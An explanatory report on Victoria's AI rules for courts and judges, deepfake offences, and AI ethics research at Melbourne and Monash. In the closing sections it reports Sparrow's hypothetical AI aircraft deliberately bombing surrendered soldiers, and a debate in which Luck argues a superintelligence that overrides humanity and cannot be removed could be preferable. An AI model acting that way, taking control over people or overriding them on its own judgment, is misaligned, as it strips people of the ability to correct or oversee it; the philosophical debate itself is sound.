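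The Supreme Court of Victoria does not require anyone to disclose AI use in advance. It can ask for information about a document, and the user must then be ready to identify the parts that AI produced and explain how they checked them. This is looser on disclosure than the court's *Guidelines for Litigants* (2024), but stricter on checking. Under the earlier guidelines, parties were ordinarily expected to disclose AI assistance to each other, and people without lawyers were encouraged to name the tool they had used.

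The main concern about AI in evidence is that it may change what a witness says. The practice note requires particular caution with affidavits and witness statements, which must reflect the person's own knowledge and words. A participant in the VLRC's inquiry warned that suggested wording can "infect recollection", so a witness might sincerely swear to a detail that came from a chatbot's wording. New South Wales goes further and generally prohibits using generative AI to write affidavits, witness statements and character references, though it allows some preparatory work. Victoria's rule is easier on people who struggle to write, but a court will have trouble telling whether a polished affidavit is in the witness's own words.

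A separate practice note covers expert reports in criminal trials. It requires experts to disclose their use of AI and any possible biases in the tool. The VLRC wanted the same for civil cases, but the civil code of conduct had not changed when Hall & Wilcox's *Supreme Court of Victoria issues AI guidelines for court users* (2026) reviewed the new rules in May.

Whether court users may enter confidential material into an AI tool depends on the tool, much as it does for public servants. They should not enter anything confidential or sensitive into public AI, including information under a suppression order. They may enter such material into closed AI, which keeps it in a controlled environment, but only after checking the contract or privacy settings to satisfy themselves that it will remain secure.

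The County Court's practice note, PNCCV 1-2026, followed soon afterwards and is very similar. A summary by the law firm Hall & Wilcox, *County Court of Victoria issues guidance on the use of AI* (2026), describes the same checking steps, caution about evidence and distinction between public and closed tools. Again, users have no general duty to disclose AI use, but they must be able to identify the AI-generated parts if the court asks.

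In both courts, inaccurate documents can lead to costs orders. Lawyers who rely on unverified AI output may have to pay those costs personally, and the court may refer them to the regulator. A practice note does not have the force of law, but the Supreme Court can consider a failure to follow one when it manages a case or awards costs.

The rules are less uniform than the VLRC had hoped. UNSW's *GenAI use in litigation* (2026) lists Australian court rules on AI, including those for the Supreme Court, the County Court and VCAT, which has its own practice note, PNVCAT 11. It lists none for the Children's Court, which received the child-protection report.

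### What judges may do

The Supreme Court had told the VLRC that it had no plans for AI guidelines for judges, but it issued some on the same day as the practice note. Under these guidelines, judges "must not use GenAI for judicial decision-making". They may use AI to organise and find case materials, produce summaries and chronologies, assist with legal research and proofread, but these uses do not replace reading or listening to the evidence and submissions. For work on cases, judges and their staff may use only tools that the court has approved.

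The 2024 guidelines contained only a short statement that the court did not use AI for decisions or reasons, because AI "does not engage in a reasoning process". That statement described judges' practice at the time. The new guidelines prohibit such use and also specify what is allowed.

Everyone who addressed the question in the VLRC's inquiry supported a ban on AI making judicial decisions. Some of the reasons for a ban, such as errors and bias, carry less weight as models improve. Australia's Chief Justice, Stephen Gageler, has said that a language model trained on the law reports could probably produce something that looks like a well-reasoned High Court judgment.

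In *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*, the VLRC's better argument is that a judge must consider the case personally and give reasons that others can examine. If software reached the conclusion and the judge merely signed it, even convincing published reasons would not explain how the decision was made. Relying on a private company's tool could also give that company influence over the courts. Both objections would still apply if the model improved.

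The boundary between deciding and assisting is harder to defend. OVIC wanted to prohibit AI even for "providing material to be used in arriving at a decision", and the Bar opposed its use in analysing evidence or in writing, editing or proofreading judgments. The Supreme Court allows AI summaries of case materials, which could easily shape what a judge notices first. As a safeguard, the judge must still read the evidence when the decision calls for it. The guidelines do not require judges to tell the parties that they used a summary, so a party would struggle to challenge an omission that influenced the result.

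### Sexual deepfakes

The VLRC considered deepfakes mainly as a problem of evidence, since a party might submit a fake recording or claim that a real one was fake. Its *Executive summary* suggests that evidence law may eventually need reform for this reason. The criminal law on sexual deepfakes, which predates the VLRC's inquiry, is in the Crimes Act 1958.

A sexual deepfake is a sexual or intimate image of a real person, digitally made or altered without that person's consent. Three offences took effect on 30 July 2023, under amendments that parliament passed in 2022. Section 53R covers producing an intimate image of another person, section 53S covers distributing one, and section 53T covers threatening to distribute one. The amendments set a maximum of three years' imprisonment for each.

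An intimate image can be a photograph or video that shows sexual activity, presents someone in a sexual manner or context, or shows intimate parts of the body. The definition includes digitally created images, even if the naked body belongs to someone else or to no real person. A person can commit the production offence without sending the image to anyone.

An adult's consent can mean that no offence is committed, but agreeing to the making of an image does not mean agreeing to its distribution. Producing or distributing an image is an offence only if the conduct is also contrary to community standards of acceptable conduct. This allows for a doctor taking a clinical photograph or a police officer handling evidence. If the person depicted is a child, the separate child abuse material offences may apply, with much higher penalties.

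Some of the best-known incidents have involved schools. In June 2024, fake nude images of about 50 girls from Bacchus Marsh Grammar, a private school west of Melbourne, circulated online. Someone had made them from photographs on the girls' social media accounts. Police arrested a teenage boy and released him pending further inquiries. The offences are an awkward fit for many school incidents like this one, because the suspect may also be a child and probably no one wants a prison sentence.

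Since September 2024, it has also been a federal offence to share sexual material of an adult, including deepfakes, online without that person's consent. The maximum sentence is six years in prison, or seven if the offender also created or altered the material. The federal offence does not cover someone who makes a deepfake but doesn't share it, while Victoria's production offence can.

It is unclear how often Victorian police have used the state offences in deepfake cases. The same sections apply to ordinary photographs and videos, so even a full count of charges would not show how many involved deepfakes.

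## What have AI ethics researchers at Melbourne and Monash argued?

Academics at the University of Melbourne and Monash University have written guidance with OVIC and made a submission to the VLRC. Some of their philosophical work covers much broader subjects, including robot weapons and superintelligence. Much of it concerns who should answer for what a machine produces, which is also a recurring problem in Victoria's rules.

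### Melbourne's Centre for AI and Digital Ethics

The University of Melbourne launched its Centre for AI and Digital Ethics (CAIDE) in 2020. Its first co-directors were Jeannie Paterson, a law professor, and Tim Miller, a computer scientist, according to the University of Melbourne's *New centre to address AI and digital ethics*. Paterson is now the sole director, with Simon Coghlan and Marc Cheong as deputies. CAIDE's *People* lists five research themes: law and legal institutions, health and wellbeing, education, society and the digital divide, and the ethics of interacting with machines. The centre also has projects on how AI affects animals and on First Nations languages, according to CAIDE's *Research and Policy*.

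CAIDE's work on the legal profession relates most closely to Victoria's court rules. In 2021 the Menzies Foundation began funding the centre's Ninian Stephen Law Program, which aimed to help lawyers respond to rapid technological change (CAIDE's *2024 Annual Report*). One product is the LawTech Snapshot Reports, an annual database of how the legal sector uses and regulates generative AI. It includes examples from law firms, community legal centres and government organisations, and policies from courts, law societies and regulators in Australia and overseas (Melbourne Law School's *From education to precision use, AI Centre eyes next five years*).

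The database makes it easier to compare rules, but an organisation's stated policy is weak evidence of what its staff do.

The program also runs an annual lecture, which Chief Justice Niall of the Supreme Court of Victoria gave in 2025. He spoke on AI and the judicial process, the year before the court issued its practice note. Paterson says the centre has contributed to law reform, but Melbourne Law School does not name a Victorian rule that changed as a result. Paterson also served on the federal government's temporary expert committee on AI regulation in 2024, according to a Broad Institute speaker biography. With renewed funding, she wants the centre to move from general AI literacy to narrower problems, such as deepfakes and the use of AI in courts and mental health care.

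### An explainer with OVIC

The clearest link between University of Melbourne researchers and a Victorian regulator is a glossary that OVIC published jointly with the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S). ADM+S (2024) announced the launch on 9 May 2024, while OVIC was still investigating the child-protection case. OVIC says Fan Yang and Jake Goldenfein, from the University of Melbourne, led the project. CAIDE lists Goldenfein as a research collaborator, but the glossary is not a CAIDE publication.

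*GenAI Concepts* (Yang, Goldenfein and Nickels, 2024) defines more than 40 terms in three parts. The technical part explains how the models work, the operational part follows a system from its training data to its use, and the regulatory part covers risks and rules. The operational part is probably the most useful for an official deciding whether to buy a tool, because it shows how many companies and datasets may be involved in a single product.

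Some of the technical entries are out of date, and at least one was imprecise when it was written. According to that entry, user feedback lets a model "continuously learn". A public servant could take this to mean that a correction typed into a chatbot fixes the model, but a model's parameters change only when its developer trains it further.

Rachel Dixon, who later signed the compliance notice against DFFH, hoped the glossary would help people make more informed decisions about using these models. OVIC's announcement does not say that the glossary shaped the investigation or any binding rule.

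### The Castan Centre's submission on courts

Monash's main documented contribution to Victorian policy is a joint submission to the VLRC's inquiry into AI in courts. The Castan Centre for Human Rights Law and the Australian Centre for Justice Innovation, both in Monash's law faculty, made the submission in December 2024.

Castan, Grant and Walker (2024), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Victoria's Courts and Tribunals*, base their argument on the state's Charter of Human Rights and Responsibilities. The Charter binds courts when they act administratively, such as when they set AI policy. Victoria's privacy Act exempts courts and tribunals from the Information Privacy Principles when they perform judicial or quasi-judicial functions. They see a tension between this exemption and the courts' Charter duty to respect privacy. Even a scheduling tool could put people's names, birth dates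 and case numbers into an AI system without their informed consent.

The submission also expresses doubt that disclosure rules would work, predicting that people would fall back on standard statements about AI without checking whether the material was true. The VLRC decided against compulsory disclosure too, but it gave other reasons, and there is no evidence that the submission influenced the decision. The objection would also apply to the Victorian Bar's proposed certificate, since a busy lawyer could sign one without checking the material.

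In their submission, Castan and colleagues argue that Victoria's civil courts don't have good enough data to test a common fear, that people without lawyers will use chatbots to flood the courts with bad documents. Testing it would require knowing how many such people use generative AI, how long their cases take and how many extra hearings they need. The researchers point to the rapid move to online hearings during the pandemic, whose effect on case times and access to justice nobody can measure properly.

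The researchers asked Court Services Victoria to build detailed datasets and asked the VLRC to add a commitment to evaluation to its principles. The eight principles the VLRC recommended in 2026 do not include this commitment. The VLRC's proposed inventory of the courts' AI tools would be useful, but it would not show how litigants' own use of AI affects their cases.

### Who answers for an autonomous weapon?

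The Monash philosopher Robert Sparrow has been writing about responsibility for machines for much longer. (Monash also set up a Data Futures Institute, but its role in AI ethics is unclear, as is whether it still operates under that name.)

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft is working properly and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should face one when an AI does it.

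His first premise is that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that an army owes its enemies at least this much, and that the families of the enemy dead are entitled to know who killed them and why. He then considers three candidates for this responsibility.

The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a system that learns from experience will make choices they could not predict or control. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

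Sparrow thinks it is unfair to blame the commanding officer once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer did not control that decision. He agrees that existing autonomous weapons are similar to artillery, where an officer who orders fire accepts the risk that shells will land off target.

The only remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and that punishment requires suffering that people could take seriously. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral person, and its death in battle would matter as much as a soldier's, so the army would lose its main reason for building it. Sparrow believes that machines will never be capable of such suffering.

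If none of the three can fairly be held responsible, using such a weapon is unethical. Sparrow compares it to sending child soldiers into battle. Commanders do not fully control child soldiers, because children make their own decisions, but the children are not mature enough to be held responsible for what they do.

Requiring a human to approve every strike would avoid the problem for a time, but he expects faster combat and vulnerable communication links to lead armies to drop that requirement. Some of the problem remains even when a human makes the final decision. A fighter pilot, for example, may have to rely on an AI system to tell friend from foe. The manager who approved the child-protection report was in a slightly similar position but, unlike the pilot, had time to open the file.

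Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, accept that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. They propose a "blank check", in which a person of sufficiently high standing could agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever the machines do. This answers the complaint about unfairness well, since a general who volunteers is not a scapegoat. It is less convincing as an account of blame, because the general would have agreed to take the punishment for a massacre but would not have made the decision to bomb those particular soldiers. Whether that is enough depends on whether the victims' families are owed a culprit or only someone who must answer to them.

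Sparrow later put more weight on a different objection, that using autonomous weapons fails to show respect for enemy combatants. He argued this in *Robots and respect* (2016), where he also made an ethical case for autonomous targeting in some settings. A published response, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), contends that autonomous weapons are no different in this respect from weapons that armies already accept. Using landmines also shows little respect for combatants, but Sparrow had already condemned anti-personnel mines in 2007, so he could accept the comparison and reject both.

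### Would a kind superintelligence leave people free?

Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that making superintelligence friendly, as many people who worry about it hope to do, would not be enough, because people would live as its pets. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in almost everything.

The argument depends on the philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom. On this view, people are unfree whenever someone else has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their choices, even if that person never uses it. Citizens can be free under a government only because they can contest its decisions and, in the end, overthrow it. A superintelligence could defeat any attempt to limit its power, so humans would be unfree however well it treated them.

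Sparrow considers some possible solutions. The AI might consult people before acting, but they could not stop it if it ignored them. Its designers might make it unable to want to harm anyone, but he doubts that they could do this to a superintelligence. A fixed idea of human interests might also turn out to be wrong. He concludes that anyone who thinks AI research could lead to superintelligence should reconsider whether to do the research. In 2023, he said he struggled to form an opinion on how likely that was.

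Morgan Luck, a philosopher at Charles Sturt University in New South Wales, wrote the most detailed reply. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, first shows that Sparrow's argument also applies to God, which Sparrow may not have wanted. God would have the power to interfere in people's choices, and nobody could overthrow God. If Sparrow is right, people should therefore hope that God does not exist. This will trouble believers, but an atheist who values freedom could agree.

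Luck's second argument is better. He imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to attack alien civilisations to protect its own luxury. A superintelligence that could never act against human interests would have to allow the attack, while one that dominated humanity could prevent it. Luck considers the second outcome better, so he concludes that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with a ruler who interferes only when it is right to do so, rather than complete freedom. He compares this to parents' power over their children, though he acknowledges that adults are not children.

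The alien case shows that domination can be better than the alternative, but Sparrow had already allowed that accepting it might sometimes be justified. The example is also persuasive partly because the reader knows that the AI is right. People living under a real superintelligence would not know this, and could not remove it if it was wrong. Luck is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler. The two papers are closer than their titles suggest, and Sparrow seems right that losing freedom is a serious harm even if the ruler is good.

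### Should AI teach university students?

In *Bullshit universities* (2025), Sparrow and his Monash colleague Gene Flenady oppose replacing university teachers with AI. They expect their arguments to apply to schools as well.

They take the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech indifferent to the truth. AI output can be accurate and still be bullshit in this sense. More fundamentally, they claim that AI cannot *tell* anyone anything, because telling is an act the speaker must answer for. A reliable chatbot can at most provide evidence, as wet umbrellas are evidence of rain.

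They go further and call the output meaningless. Their example, from the philosopher Robert Brandom, is a small child who announces that the house is on fire and then starts playing with a teddy bear. The child does not understand the word "fire", because understanding it involves being disposed to act in certain ways. They argue that machines cannot act because they are not moral agents, so the sentences machines produce have no meaning.

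This step is doubtful. A child who shouts "fire" and runs outside surely means it, even if she is too young to be morally responsible. Sparrow himself accepts, when discussing child soldiers, that children can act without being responsible. AI agents can now also act on what they say, such as by reporting a fault in a program and then fixing it.

The argument about teaching does not depend on the claim about meaning. Sparrow and Flenady point out that students learn skills by practising them with people who already have them, and learn why a subject matters from teachers who care about it. Students who let AI write for them may never learn to work out what they think. Sparrow and Flenady also doubt that AI would remain an assistant, because teachers would stop checking a marking tool that was usually right, and universities would be tempted to replace staff once machines were cheaper. They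 want smaller classes, with AI skills taught in separate units.

They admit that many universities already fall short of the education they describe. AI could also reach people who have no access to a university. They leave open whether an inferior education would be better than none for those people.

In a second paper, *Cut the bullshit*, Flenady and Sparrow (2025) object to calling AI a "tutor" or "collaborator". Universities that use these terms tend to make students responsible for checking AI output, but students are at university because they cannot yet judge it reliably. The paper does not call for a total ban. Victoria's public servants and lawyers are also responsible for checking AI output, which is fairer because they have professional training.

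*The intellectual bankruptcy of anti-AI academic alarmism*, a rebuttal in the journal *Teaching in Higher Education*, accuses the pair of confusing human intentions with a statistical process designed for accuracy. It adds that people have for centuries learned from tools that are not agents. The pair's answer for books is that they have authors who stand behind them, but this is harder to apply to a calculator or a flight simulator.

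Andrew Routledge of the University of Liverpool criticises the "bullshit" label more generally. In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025), he argues that it conflicts with the consensus on good teaching and undermines efforts to reduce harm. In a shorter article, *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025), he calls for concepts that identify particular kinds of bad output or use. This seems right for a teacher deciding what to allow, because the "bullshit" label applies equally to a correct explanation and a fabricated citation. Routledge's argument does not address the worry that students will have fewer human teachers, which is the stronger part of Sparrow and Flenady's case.
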